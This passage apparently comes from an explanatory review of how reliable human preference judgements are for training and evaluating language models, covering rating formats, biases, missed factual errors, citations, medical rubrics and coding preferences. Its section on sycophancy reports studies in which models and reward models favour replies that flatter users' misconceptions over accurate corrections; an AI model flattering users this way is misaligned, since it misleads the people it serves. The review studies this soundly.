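Different people gave the scores and the comparisons, so the mismatch doesn't show that individuals contradicted themselves. Some of it would have appeared even with a single format. When four people compared the same pairs, the fourth matched the majority of the other three only 63% of the time, with half credit when just one side called a tie. The annotators' explanations suggest that the format mattered too. In one example, those comparing the answers chose the denser one and found the other dull, while those scoring them marked the denser one down for being dense and for not following the task.

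Bansal and colleagues then tested whether the format affects which model looks better. They trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons. GPT-3.5 supplied both kinds of feedback because human ratings cost too much. Each reward model picked the best of 64 answers from Alpaca, a small language model. People then judged the picks against answers from an OpenAI model, using both formats. The table gives the gain in win rate over answers picked at random.

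| How people judged the answers | Picks by the score-trained reward model | Picks by the comparison-trained reward model |
|---|---|---|
| By comparing them | +5.3 points | +11.2 points |
| By scoring them | +5.0 points | +4.3 points |

The comparison-trained reward model looks twice as good in the comparison row and slightly worse in the scoring row. The 0.7-point deficit is too small to mean much with 553 test instructions, so scoring removes the model's large advantage but doesn't really reverse the ranking. A developer who both trains and evaluates with comparisons may be partly measuring how well the model has learned what people notice when they see two answers side by side.

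### Order, length and wording

The order of two answers can influence the choice between them. Bansal and colleagues showed the language model GPT-3.5 each pair in both orders and recorded a tie when its choice changed, which gave ties in 47% of cases. The similarity scores that barely moved when the order was reversed suggest that people can be much more consistent, at least on a simpler question. Developers can also limit the harm by randomising the order, so that an annotator who tends to pick the first answer favours neither model. The habit then adds random error, which averaging can remove.

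Evidence that annotators prefer longer text is mixed. In the summarisation experiments of 2020, length accounted for about a third of the advantage of training on ratings. Bansal and colleagues found no such preference in their human comparisons. Preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words, and scores did not rise with length. But they had capped answers at a short length, and caution that people may prefer longer answers in other settings.

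Some of the bias may come from reward models. Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models trained on human preferences rely too much on simple features such as length when scoring unfamiliar pairs. The models also use much of their capacity to memorise pairs that humans scored far apart, although pairs with close scores are harder to predict.

The wording of instructions also affects annotators' judgements. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites a study in which paraphrasing the guidelines lowered agreement from a kappa of 0.81 to 0.72, even though annotators confirmed that the tasks were equivalent. Agreement dropped similarly in the paper's own test with ten annotators. Instructions for judging "helpfulness" leave more room for interpretation than most, so rewording them could plausibly have a larger effect.

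### What better collection can fix

One reply is that statisticians know how to handle unreliable data. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates annotators who make more mistakes when answers are close in quality, following the same curve as the Bradley–Terry formula. The three-day repeat test is consistent with this pattern, because slight preferences changed more often than strong ones. Models can also learn from the strength of a preference. According to *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), training on graded judgements makes a reward model less confident when the difference is subtle.

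Ghafouri and colleagues answer that a single noise model can't distinguish an absent opinion from one that depends on the wording of the question. They have a point, but it matters less when two texts are close in quality than when the wording biases the judgements. Learning either preference does a model little harm if annotators waver between two equally good Hastings entries, but the model can learn the wrong lesson if they waver because the word "alarm" appears in one prompt and not in another.

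A "no preference" option is easy to offer and lets people without an opinion say so. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used it in 148 of the 821 judgements that the researchers kept, and Bansal and colleagues' annotators called 31% of their comparisons equal. Forcing a choice would have turned all of these into apparent preferences. But the option doesn't remove the instability, because the participants who repeated their judgements had it and still changed many of them.

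Attention checks show whether someone is reading, but a careful reader can still have no view. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of 972 judgements because of failed checks, incomplete pairs or odd behaviour. Ghafouri and colleagues say that inconsistencies persist among people who pass such checks. They also found that age, education, politics and other traits hardly predicted who would be inconsistent, so developers can't solve the problem by selecting annotators on those traits.

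Repeating some questions can distinguish settled tastes from indecision, which adding annotators can't do. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between. For a project with 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5% adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. That seems a small price for finding out whether the ratings reflect stable opinions.

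Developers must then decide what to do with the unstable judgements. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only the 291 pairs with a strong preference for training and testing. But weak evidence can add up over tens of thousands of comparisons, as Stiennon and colleagues found with low-confidence choices, so giving unstable judgements less weight is probably safer than discarding them.

### Where judgements hold steady

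Annotators' judgements are most likely to be stable when one answer is clearly better. If someone asks for a 100-word summary and gets one readable summary and one rambling page, most annotators would make the same choice if asked again a week later.

Annotators' judgements are less stable when the answers are close in quality, or when an answer can be good in conflicting ways. One PRISM user asked for a small story about chicken and dumplings, received advice on planning a cookbook, and scored the reply 100 on one occasion and 50 on another. The reply failed as a story, but the user may have found the advice useful. Similarly, a neutral answer to a question about politics or morals can seem balanced one day and evasive the next.

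Breaking the question into parts can help annotators agree. In *DMoERM*, three annotators comparing pairs of creative texts agreed more often on the overall winner when they first scored each text on how well it met the request, expressiveness, readability, richness and logic. This may have made their judgements more stable, or it may have led them all to add up the same five qualities. Agreeing on what to add up is most of what a developer wants for an encyclopedia entry, but a short story can score well on all five qualities and still be forgettable.

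## Informative text: whether readers can tell what is true

An annotator can be sure of their opinion of an encyclopedia entry and still be wrong about whether it is accurate. If the entry says William the Conqueror was crowned in Winchester rather than Westminster, the grammar and layout won't reveal the mistake, and an annotator who doesn't know where he was crowned has no reason to lower the rating. Ratings of informative text therefore reflect accuracy only to the extent that annotators are able and willing to notice errors.

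### Which faults lower a score

In 2023, Hosking and colleagues measured how much different faults lower a text's score. They collected 900 texts from three tasks: summarising a news article, writing a product description and answering a how-to question. Four language models wrote most of the texts, and the rest were human-written references. One group of crowdworkers scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, imagining how happy they would be to receive it. A different group marked the same texts for ten types of error, from spelling mistakes to false statements, with instructions to check facts on Google or Wikipedia.

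The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the score, holding the other types constant. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most. Factual errors and inconsistency, which here means misrepresenting material in the request, lowered it much less. The estimated effect of four types was zero, but these errors were so rare that the researchers could hardly have detected an effect.

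The regression can't show that people don't mind falsehoods. It relates one group's error marks to another group's scores, so factual errors would get a low weight whether the scorers noticed them and didn't mind or never noticed them. Some of the difference may also come from mistakes in marking. The people marking errors agreed less about factual errors than about refusals, and random mistakes make an error's estimated weight smaller.

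The people who marked errors also gave each text an overall score. For almost every type of error, their scores followed the errors more closely than the first group's did. This suggests that people give errors more weight after looking for them, although two judgements by the same person would tend to match anyway.

### Confident mistakes

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues tested whether an answer's tone affects how many errors people find. They gave the models hidden instructions to write cautiously ("as if you are unfamiliar with the topic"), authoritatively and persuasively, in simple language, or in complex language. Crowdworkers marked errors in the resulting 1,500 texts, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of these themselves, as a substitute for expert judgement. The table gives the share of texts in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

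| Tone requested | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive texts, where the researchers found the most, and their ranking of all three tones was the reverse of the researchers'. If the crowdworkers had missed the same share of errors in every tone, they would still have ranked the tones correctly. But they missed a larger share in the assertive texts, and averaging across crowdworkers would not have removed this shared bias.

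The researchers checked only about 60 texts for each tone, so each of their percentages is based on roughly six to 14 errors, and the order of the tones in their column could be partly luck. The difference between 2.2% and 24.6% is much too large to be luck. Complex language did not have the same effect. Crowdworkers found factual errors in 5.1% of the simple texts and 4.4% of the complex ones, while the researchers found them in 25.0% and 18.6%.

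Assertive texts also received higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and quality. This is weaker evidence of bias than the error marks, because assertiveness may not have caused the higher scores. A good answer may sound assertive because it has a lot of useful content, and a model told to act ignorant will often write a worse answer. The cautious instruction, for example, raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%.

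The study has other limits. It used models from 2023 and only three kinds of task, and its "experts" had designed the experiment and had a hypothesis about the result. Newer models presumably make fewer obvious mistakes, but the mistakes that remain in a good answer may be harder to find.

### Ten cups of coffee

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) planted errors in answers so that they knew in advance which were worse. They had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, write several answers to each of 40 general questions. Some were correct, some contained minor or major factual errors, and some were in the flawed English of a language learner. Each version came in lengths of about 100 and 50 words. Minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers. Major errors included bad advice, such as drinking ten cups of coffee a day to cope with stress.

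The judges saw two answers at a time and chose the better one or declared a tie. They were 377 crowdworkers, 20 "experts" with master's degrees from English-speaking countries, and two language models, GPT-4 and Claude 1. Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, which predict A's average result against B, counting a tie as half a win:

Expected result for A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

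| Version of the answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| One minor error, 100 words | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 |
| Several major errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 |
| Grammatical mistakes, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |

By this formula, the correct 100-word answer should beat the one with major errors 59% of the time with crowd judges, 83% with expert judges and 97% with GPT-4. The crowd preferred the long answer with major errors to the short correct one by 58% to 42%, while the experts preferred the short correct one by 69% to 31%.

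Crowd workers could have doubted the ten cups of coffee without looking anything up, so their ratings suggest inattention more than ignorance. They had to wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice, but most people would need closer to a minute just to read two 100-word answers.

Minor errors were harder to catch. The experts' ratings imply that the correct answer would beat the one with a single minor error only 54% of the time. An invented name is hard to notice without looking it up, and it may not matter much to the reader. These ratings are rough because the experts were not specialists in the questions' subjects and judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons.

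GPT-4 separated correct answers from false ones most sharply, but it also rated answers with bad grammar below answers with major factual errors. The answers it judged were its own, edited by the researchers, which is another reason not to treat its ratings as the standard.

### Agreeing with a mistaken user

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, makes errors attractive as well as hard to see. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They compared replies that only corrected the user, corrected the user and explained why, or argued convincingly that the user was right. The sycophantic replies were unusually persuasive because the researchers generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept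 the one that a reward model scored highest.

The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored a sycophantic reply, which argued for the user's misconception, higher than a bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. The sycophantic reply may have scored higher partly because it was more detailed, since the bare correction gave no explanation. Comparing the sycophantic reply with an explained correction is a better test of whether the model rewards truth, because both replies make an argument. The model usually scored the explained correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time.

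Sharma and colleagues also showed the explained corrections and sycophantic replies to crowdworkers, with five people judging each pair. The crowdworkers tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were not the users who had stated the misconceptions, so flattery is a poor explanation for their mistakes. They had to choose between two good arguments on an unfamiliar subject, without internet access.

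The same researchers used GPT-4 to label 23 features of the answers in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer annotators preferred. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

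Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. They had a language model grade how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable answer was preferred than the less agreeable one. Community Alignment is a dataset of comparisons by annotators in five countries.

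| User's claim | Anthropic's data | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about facts | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

On factual questions, annotators favoured agreement more when the user was right than when the facts were in dispute, so some of their apparent preference for flattery is a preference for correct answers. Arena's figure for invalid claims about morals and relationships is the worrying exception. Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, which may give them more reason to enjoy being told they are right, but the datasets differ in too many ways to be sure. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which users rated sycophantic answers higher in quality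 and trusted sycophantic models more.

### Citations that don't support the claim

Putting sources beside an answer is an obvious way to help readers check it, and many assistants that search the web now do this. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed 12,652 votes by users who had compared answers from two such assistants. They added terms for length, citations and other features to the Bradley–Terry model to estimate how each was related to an answer's chance of winning. For about 800 conversations, a language model also checked whether each cited page supported the claim it was attached to.

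An answer's chance of winning rose with its number of supporting citations (coefficient 0.285) and almost as much with its number of irrelevant ones (0.273). If two answers are otherwise equal, the one that is one unit ahead on the paper's normalised scale for either kind of citation has a 57% chance of winning. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

These are correlations. Thorough answers may contain more citations, both supporting and irrelevant, and users may be rewarding the thoroughness. A claim can also be true even if its cited source is irrelevant. Still, if users often opened the links, irrelevant citations would probably help an answer less than supporting ones.

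Users also favoured answers that cited technical sites, community blogs and social media, while answers that cited Wikipedia were slightly less likely to win. The researchers read some of the rejected answers and found that the Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question, or too old when someone asked about a recent event such as a sports result. This explains the result better than poor judgement by users.

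Other results suggest that content matters to users. In Arena's general section, Miroyan and colleagues compared a Gemini model with and without web search, removing the inline citations from the search version. Users still preferred the search version for looking up facts. The coefficient for length was also smaller for factual lookups (0.156) than for all requests (0.334), so longer answers seem to impress people less when they only want a fact.

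Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, asked 402 people which of two Wikipedia sentences needed a citation more. People chose medical sentences over those from each of the seven other categories, between 57% and 76% of the time. They also chose sentences containing numbers 62% of the time. They apparently want sources most where a mistake could do harm or where a figure has to be exact. Some language models' choices differed from people's. Mistral Small chose sentences with numbers 23% less often than people did, though GPT-5 was within 1% of the human rate. The study measured where people want citations, not whether they would read them.

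### Not caring, not knowing and not having time

Readers may fail to mark a text down for false statements because they don't care much about truth, can't check it, or don't have enough time. If they don't care, developers could tell annotators to put accuracy first or ask them to score it separately. If they can't check, they need sources, expert knowledge or some other help. Lack of time is the simplest problem to address, because developers can pay annotators to spend longer on each text.

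Indifference seems the least likely reason that readers let serious errors pass. Crowdworkers tended to choose truthful answers over sycophantic ones even without internet access, Wu and Aji's experts marked bad advice down heavily, and truthfulness raised an answer's chances of being preferred in Anthropic's data. Readers may well be indifferent to small errors, such as the name of a meditation teacher who doesn't exist.

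Lack of time probably explains much of this. Hosking and colleagues paid workers 60 pence to mark errors in a pair of texts, and report median pay of over £13 an hour. A typical pair therefore took less than three minutes, in which the worker had to read both texts, consider up to ten types of error in each and look up any doubtful facts. Workers who gave only an overall score received 30 pence a pair, which works out at less than a minute and a half. In that time they could notice a refusal but could hardly have verified a product's specifications.

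More time would not enable raters to catch every error. Wu and Aji's experts spent about two minutes on each comparison, which was enough to catch the absurd advice but few of the minor errors. In the research Casper and colleagues cite, people with unlimited time still missed over half of the critical errors in summaries. On the hardest misconceptions in Sharma and colleagues' experiment, crowdworkers probably lacked knowledge rather than time, because they had only two short arguments to read and could not look anything up.

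People probably miss obvious errors mainly because they rush, while being unable to check matters more for obscure errors. To measure how much each contributes, researchers would have to separately vary the time, tools and instructions they give people to judge the same texts.

### What helped

Hosking and colleagues told the crowdworkers who marked errors to check facts with Google or Wikipedia, but the crowdworkers found factual errors in only 4.3% of the ordinary texts, while the researchers themselves found them in 20.3%. The low pay per pair gave the crowdworkers little reason to follow the instruction.

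Asking about accuracy separately helped only some judges. Wu and Aji repeated their experiment with separate questions about accuracy, helpfulness and language. With a single score, GPT-4 had rated long answers with several minor errors above short correct ones, by 1206 to 1096. When asked only about accuracy, it rated the long answers 993 and the short ones 1158. The crowd did not improve in the same way, rating short correct answers 963 for accuracy and short answers with several major errors 955. A separate question helps judges who noticed an error but let another quality outweigh it, but not judges who missed the error.

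Marking errors sentence by sentence gives the reader less to check at once, and an AI system can add a verdict or critique. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several kinds of help for people judging whether sentences were factually correct. When raters saw the assistant's verdict with its evidence and reasoning, or with a confidence level, they tended to follow it too readily, including when it was wrong. Showing evidence without a verdict avoided this problem. A debate and a plain list of search results made no difference to raters' accuracy, whether the assistant was right or wrong, so raters may have ignored both. No form of help led raters to the right answer every time, even when the assistant's verdict was correct.

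Average accuracy can hide raters' over-reliance on the assistant. Suppose raters working alone judge 70% of sentences correctly, and the assistant judges 90% correctly. Raters who always copied the assistant would improve to 90%, but they would no longer catch any of its mistakes. This is especially risky if the assistant makes the same factual errors as the model that wrote the text, because the raters were supposed to check the text independently.

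AI critiques did much better in the DeepFact experiment, where the judges were specialists in the field and so better able to reject a bad critique. The two results are compatible if AI help works best for people who could judge the evidence themselves. Ordinary annotators, who need the help most, would then benefit less from it.

### Doctors with a rubric

Developers can also have experts decide in advance what a good answer must contain. Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers. The criteria can carry negative as well as positive points, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes. One criterion might be whether the answer told someone with chest pain to call an ambulance. The grader then answers a specific yes-or-no question instead of searching the whole text for unknown faults.

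Physicians still disagree about whether answers meet the criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, usually two for each combination of answer and criterion. The physicians split in 22.5% of cases, and any two gave the same verdict about 78% of the time. But they judged the criterion met 77% of the time, and two physicians answering at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is therefore only about 0.38.

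Borgohain and Mariathas also report that HealthBench found 55–75% agreement between physicians, apparently on a different measure, and the same range between physicians and a language model. An automatic grader can therefore agree with physicians about as well as they agree with one another. That makes it practical to grade many answers, but it doesn't show that either the grader or the physicians are right.

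Replacing unusually strict or lenient physicians would hardly reduce disagreement. Differences in strictness between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from particular cases and random variation. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points.

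The odds that physicians disagreed were 2.55 times as high for prompts with missing context or ambiguous wording as for prompts with no uncertainty. Physicians were no more likely than usual to disagree where medicine had no clear answer. People who write test questions can easily prevent some of the disagreement by including the patient's age, symptoms and other details a doctor would ask for. But missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the total variance, so most of the disagreement would remain.

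These figures also don't measure how well physicians recognise false statements. Three language models classified about 70% of the criteria as value judgements, such as whether an answer was appropriate, and physicians can disagree about these while accepting the same facts. They disagreed most often on criteria about seeking more context (30%) and least often on those about hedging (19%).

A rubric also covers only what its writers thought to include, so an answer could meet every medical criterion and still contain an invented detail.

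## Code: what preferences add to running the program

Researchers can compare people's judgements of code with the result of running it. If a function should return 55, a computer can check whether it does in well under a second. Hosking and colleagues, by contrast, had to check texts themselves to find the false statements their crowdworkers had missed, and they may have missed some too. But running a program tests only part of its quality. Programmers also have to read the code, change it later and fit it into a larger project, which can be difficult even when the program gives all the right answers.

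### Two functions that pass the same tests

A unit test runs a small piece of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a function that uses a loop to return the nth Fibonacci number. (Each Fibonacci number is the sum of the previous two, as in 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5.) Here are two possible answers in Python.

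```
def fib(n):
    if n < 2:
        return n
    return fib(n - 1) + fib(n - 2)
```

```
def fib(n):
    a, b = 0, 1
    for _ in range(n):
        a, b = b, a + b
    return a
```

Three unit tests might check that fib(0) is 0, fib(1) is 1 and fib(10) is 55. Both functions pass all three, but the user asked for a loop, and the first function instead calls itself on the two previous numbers. The user may have wanted a loop for speed, since the first function makes more than 330 million calls to find fib(40), while the second runs its loop 40 times.

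Developers of coding models usually report pass@1, the share of problems on which a model's first attempt passes every test. Both Fibonacci functions would count as full successes, so training with these tests as the verifiable reward would not favor the loop. A programmer who compared the two would probably choose the loop, and that choice would provide information that the tests don't.

### What developers notice in a pair of programs

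Preferences can also miss what a test would catch. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked 18 software developers to compare pairs of short programs for which the researchers already knew the better one. In 660 pairs, one program was correct and the other had failed a test. In 352, both were correct but one needed fewer processor instructions. In the remaining 207, an automatic analyser had found a security flaw in one program, and the other was a repaired version.

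Three developers judged each pair of programs, and the researchers scored the majority's choice, giving half credit when the majority was undecided. The developers scored 84.9% on correctness, 74.9% on efficiency and 59.7% on security. Guessing would score 50%. The paper also reports the share of undecided cases, so readers can calculate how often the majority picked the wrong program.

| Quality judged | Chose the better program | Undecided | Chose the worse program |
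|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% |
| Efficiency | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% |
| Security | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% |

The low security score comes almost entirely from cases where developers saw no difference between the programs. When they did choose, they chose correctly about 87% of the time. A reward model trained on these judgements would learn little about security, but most of what it learned would be correct. Efficiency is more worrying for training, because developers preferred the slower program in a fifth of the pairs.

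The developers' confidence ratings did not reveal these failures. None of them reported low confidence in any category. On security, they gave 81% of their answers with high confidence and the other 19% with very high confidence, although they had missed most of the flaws.

Several language models of the time scored above 95% on the security pairs, so the flaws weren't especially obscure. The same models did much worse than people on correctness, with a best score of 68.9%, though newer models would presumably do better. The comparison suggests that the developers lacked security expertise rather than care. They were generalists, and they spent about nine minutes on each security or efficiency pair, compared with just under seven on each correctness pair.

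The developers wrote in their notes that they could test a program by hand to see whether it was correct, but that efficiency and security were harder to judge without special knowledge. Some of their success on correctness may therefore have come from running the programs. If so, the 84.9% overstates how well people can judge correctness by reading.

This kind of judgement is also expensive. Liu and colleagues report that each developer took an average of 7.8 minutes per pair, or 23.4 minutes for all three, and estimate the cost at $6.10 per pair. Their estimate assumes California's minimum wage, which few experienced programmers would accept. At $60 an hour, the same three judgements would cost more than $23. Running a test costs almost nothing once someone has written it, although some programs need particular hardware or software versions, and an incomplete program may not run at all.

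The researchers also asked developers which of two programs they would actually use, without naming a criterion. Three developers compared each pair of answers. The researchers started from 309 tasks and ended up with only 145 pairs on which the developers' preferences didn't conflict. In some pairs, the two programs had different advantages, so the developers could reasonably disagree.

### Accepted suggestions and saved minutes

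A programmer with a task to finish should judge code better than an annotator, because the programmer finds out whether the code helped. Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, recruited 243 people, most of them computer science students, and gave each 35 minutes to work on a set of programming tasks. Some worked without AI. The others had one of seven models, which either suggested code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window.

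The researchers timed the tasks and recorded several signs of preference: how often people accepted a suggestion, how often they copied code from a chat reply, and how helpful they rated the model out of 10. People without AI took 400 seconds per task on average.

| Model | Change in time per task | Suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | +10 seconds | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |
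| CodeLlama-34b | −64 seconds | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |

People saved time with CodeLlama-34b but not with CodeLlama-7b, yet they accepted fewer of the larger model's suggestions and rated it less helpful. Their comments partly explain why. They complained that its suggestions had little to do with the code they had already written or were in the wrong programming language. Its chat version also took about ten seconds to reply instead of five. These problems annoyed people but didn't noticeably slow them down.

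Mozannar and colleagues conclude that programmers' preferences don't correlate with their performance, which is a strong claim to base on so few models. The difference between 5% and 9% of suggestions accepted and the 64-second difference could both easily be due to chance. The strongest evidence comes from comparing the two chat versions of CodeLlama. People using the larger model finished tasks 22.8% faster, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.8% to 38.7%. The study shows that acceptance doesn't always match usefulness, but not how often the two differ.

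The study also suggests a way to collect better preferences. The researchers checked whether each accepted suggestion was still in the person's code 15, 30 and 60 seconds later. Suggestions from CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5 survived more often than those from CodeLlama-7b, which matches the time savings. People sometimes accept a suggestion just to look at it properly and then delete it, so what they keep is probably a better sign of value than what they accept.

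Programmers can also be wrong about how much time a tool saves them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, with AI randomly allowed or disallowed for each task. Beforehand, they expected AI to cut the time by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had cut the time by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

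On a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers would have spent about 119 minutes and believed they had spent 80. They may have valued something other than speed, such as less typing or effort. But anyone building coding tools who relied on the developers' impressions would have concluded that the tool made them faster.

The slowdown finding is now out of date. METR (2026) repeated the study with AI tools from late 2025 and estimated that developers from the original group took 18% less time with AI, while newly recruited ones took 4% less. The confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second, so both include no effect.

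METR thinks AI probably did speed developers up, and by more than these figures suggest, because the experiment lost some of the developers and tasks that stood to gain most. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), many developers now also run AI agents on several tasks at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to interpret. Some developers report very large speed-ups and may be right, but the 2025 trial gave METR good reason not to take such reports at face value.

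### Thirty instructions a computer can check

Preferences also reflect qualities that tests don't measure. In Copilot Arena, programmers choose between code snippets from different models. Zhong and colleagues report that the resulting rankings correlate weakly or even negatively with the models' scores on popular tests of correctness. The programmers may have judged badly, or they may have cared about something the tests didn't measure.

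Zhong and colleagues suspected that people's preferences also depend on whether a model follows instructions about how to write the code, which running the program doesn't test. They started with more than 800 rules from Ruff, a program that checks Python code for bad style and common mistakes, and reduced them to 30 instructions, adding a few about documentation outside the code. One limits the length of a line, usually to between 79 and 88 characters. Another limits how many branches a function can have, and a third requires a particular format for documentation. Each instruction has an automatic check, so no person has to judge whether the code follows it.

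They then added five relevant instructions to each of 2,195 programming problems that already had unit tests. About half the problems were everyday tasks and the rest came from programming contests. They tested 31 models, giving the instructions either all at once or one at a time over a conversation.

When given all five instructions at once, no model followed them all on even half the problems. The best results were 46.75% on everyday tasks, by Claude 4 Opus, and 40.95% on contest problems, by GPT-5. These figures are low because small failures add up. Claude 4 Opus followed each individual instruction 85.6% of the time, and at that rate, five independent steps would all succeed only 46% of the time.

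The extra instructions also made the programs less likely to work, although none of them concerned what the programs should do. With five instructions in one prompt, pass@1 fell by an average of 5.9% on everyday tasks and 6.6% on contest problems. These are relative falls, so a model that had solved 50% of the everyday tasks would now solve about 47%. Models followed more of the instructions when given them one at a time, but pass@1 on everyday tasks then fell by an average of 9.3%. A few models improved instead, including Claude 4 Opus, which solved about 2% more of the everyday tasks when it received all five instructions at once.

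The researchers then compared both abilities with people's preferences. Arena, the public voting site, was called LMArena at the time and had collected more than 800,000 votes on coding requests. For each model, the researchers took its coding rating, its pass@1 on the original problems, and how often it followed a single added instruction. They show the correlations in a chart, but the scores in the appendix allow anyone to calculate them. For the everyday tasks and the 30 models that had ratings, they are:

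| Score | Correlation with Arena coding rating |
|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 0.66 |
| Instruction following alone | 0.70 |
| 60% correctness and 40% instruction following | 0.75 |

The mixture does best, but only slightly. Zhong and colleagues chose its weights to get the highest correlation, so it can't do worse than its better component on the same data. The result would be more convincing if the same weights also predicted the ratings of models released later.

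The correlations also compare whole models, not individual answers. Newer models tend to be better at most things, so a model that keeps its lines short may also be better at explaining code or guessing what the user meant. Arena's voters were also not checking these 30 rules. The correlations therefore show that people like code from models that follow instructions well, but not that they like it because it follows instructions.

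Correctness mostly separates the weakest models from the others. Without the two models with the lowest pass@1, the correlation between correctness and the ratings falls from 0.66 to about 0.46, while the correlation between instruction following and the ratings falls only from 0.70 to about 0.63. This supports the researchers' view that instruction following matters more once models are reasonably competent. On contest problems, however, correctness alone predicted the ratings better than instruction following alone.

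### When the tests are at fault

When voters and tests disagree, the voters are sometimes right, because a single set of tests can rank models in the wrong order. On the everyday tasks, GPT-5's pass@1 was 46.5%, lower than the 49.8% of GPT-4o, a much older OpenAI model. On the contest problems, GPT-5 scored 71.5% and GPT-4o 42.8%. Arena's voters also favoured GPT-5, and the gap between the two models' ratings implies that it would win about 66% of direct comparisons.

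A test can also reject a good program. One of the 30 instructions is to open files with Python's newer pathlib tools instead of the built-in open function. Some tests replace the open function with an imitation so they can run without real files. A program that follows the instruction bypasses the imitation, tries to open a file that doesn't exist and fails, although it would work for a user. Zhong and colleagues warn about this and advise against using the instruction with code tested this way.

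A faulty program can also pass its tests. Liu and colleagues used a collection with many extra tests per problem for their pairs on correctness, because small test sets can miss subtle bugs.

Even accurate tests may measure something that matters less to the user as models improve. In the 2024 experiment with programmers, the chat version of GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, but people using it finished their tasks only 8.3% faster. The confidence interval ran from 11.2% slower to 24.6% faster, so there may have been no gain. The programmer still has to understand the task, explain it to the model and fit the answer into the existing code, and a better answer speeds up only some of that work.

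Some problems with code appear only long after it is written. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) cites a study of open-source projects that had adopted an AI coding agent. The projects at first developed faster, but their code became more complex and triggered more warnings from automatic checkers, and these accumulated problems were associated with slower development later. Unit tests wouldn't have shown this, because complicated code can pass them. A programmer comparing two snippets might have noticed that one was harder to follow, but probably couldn't have foreseen how much trouble it would cause after a year of further changes.

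### Good judgement or tidy looks

When programmers' choices depart from test results, they may be noticing that code is easy to read, does no more than the user asked and fits what the user was trying to do. Or they may be rewarding neat layout and confident comments, as some annotators do when rating informative text. Under both explanations, test results alone would be a poor guide to preferences, so showing that they are doesn't settle which explanation is right.

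Arena's ratings offer evidence that an answer's appearance affects whether people prefer it. The site publishes ratings with and without an adjustment for style (features such as length and formatting). In September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro led Claude 4 Opus on coding by 38 points without the adjustment, enough to win about 55% of comparisons, but trailed it by 11 points with the adjustment. Style therefore determined which of these two leading models ranked higher. However, a longer or better formatted answer can also be more useful, so the adjustment may remove some real merit.

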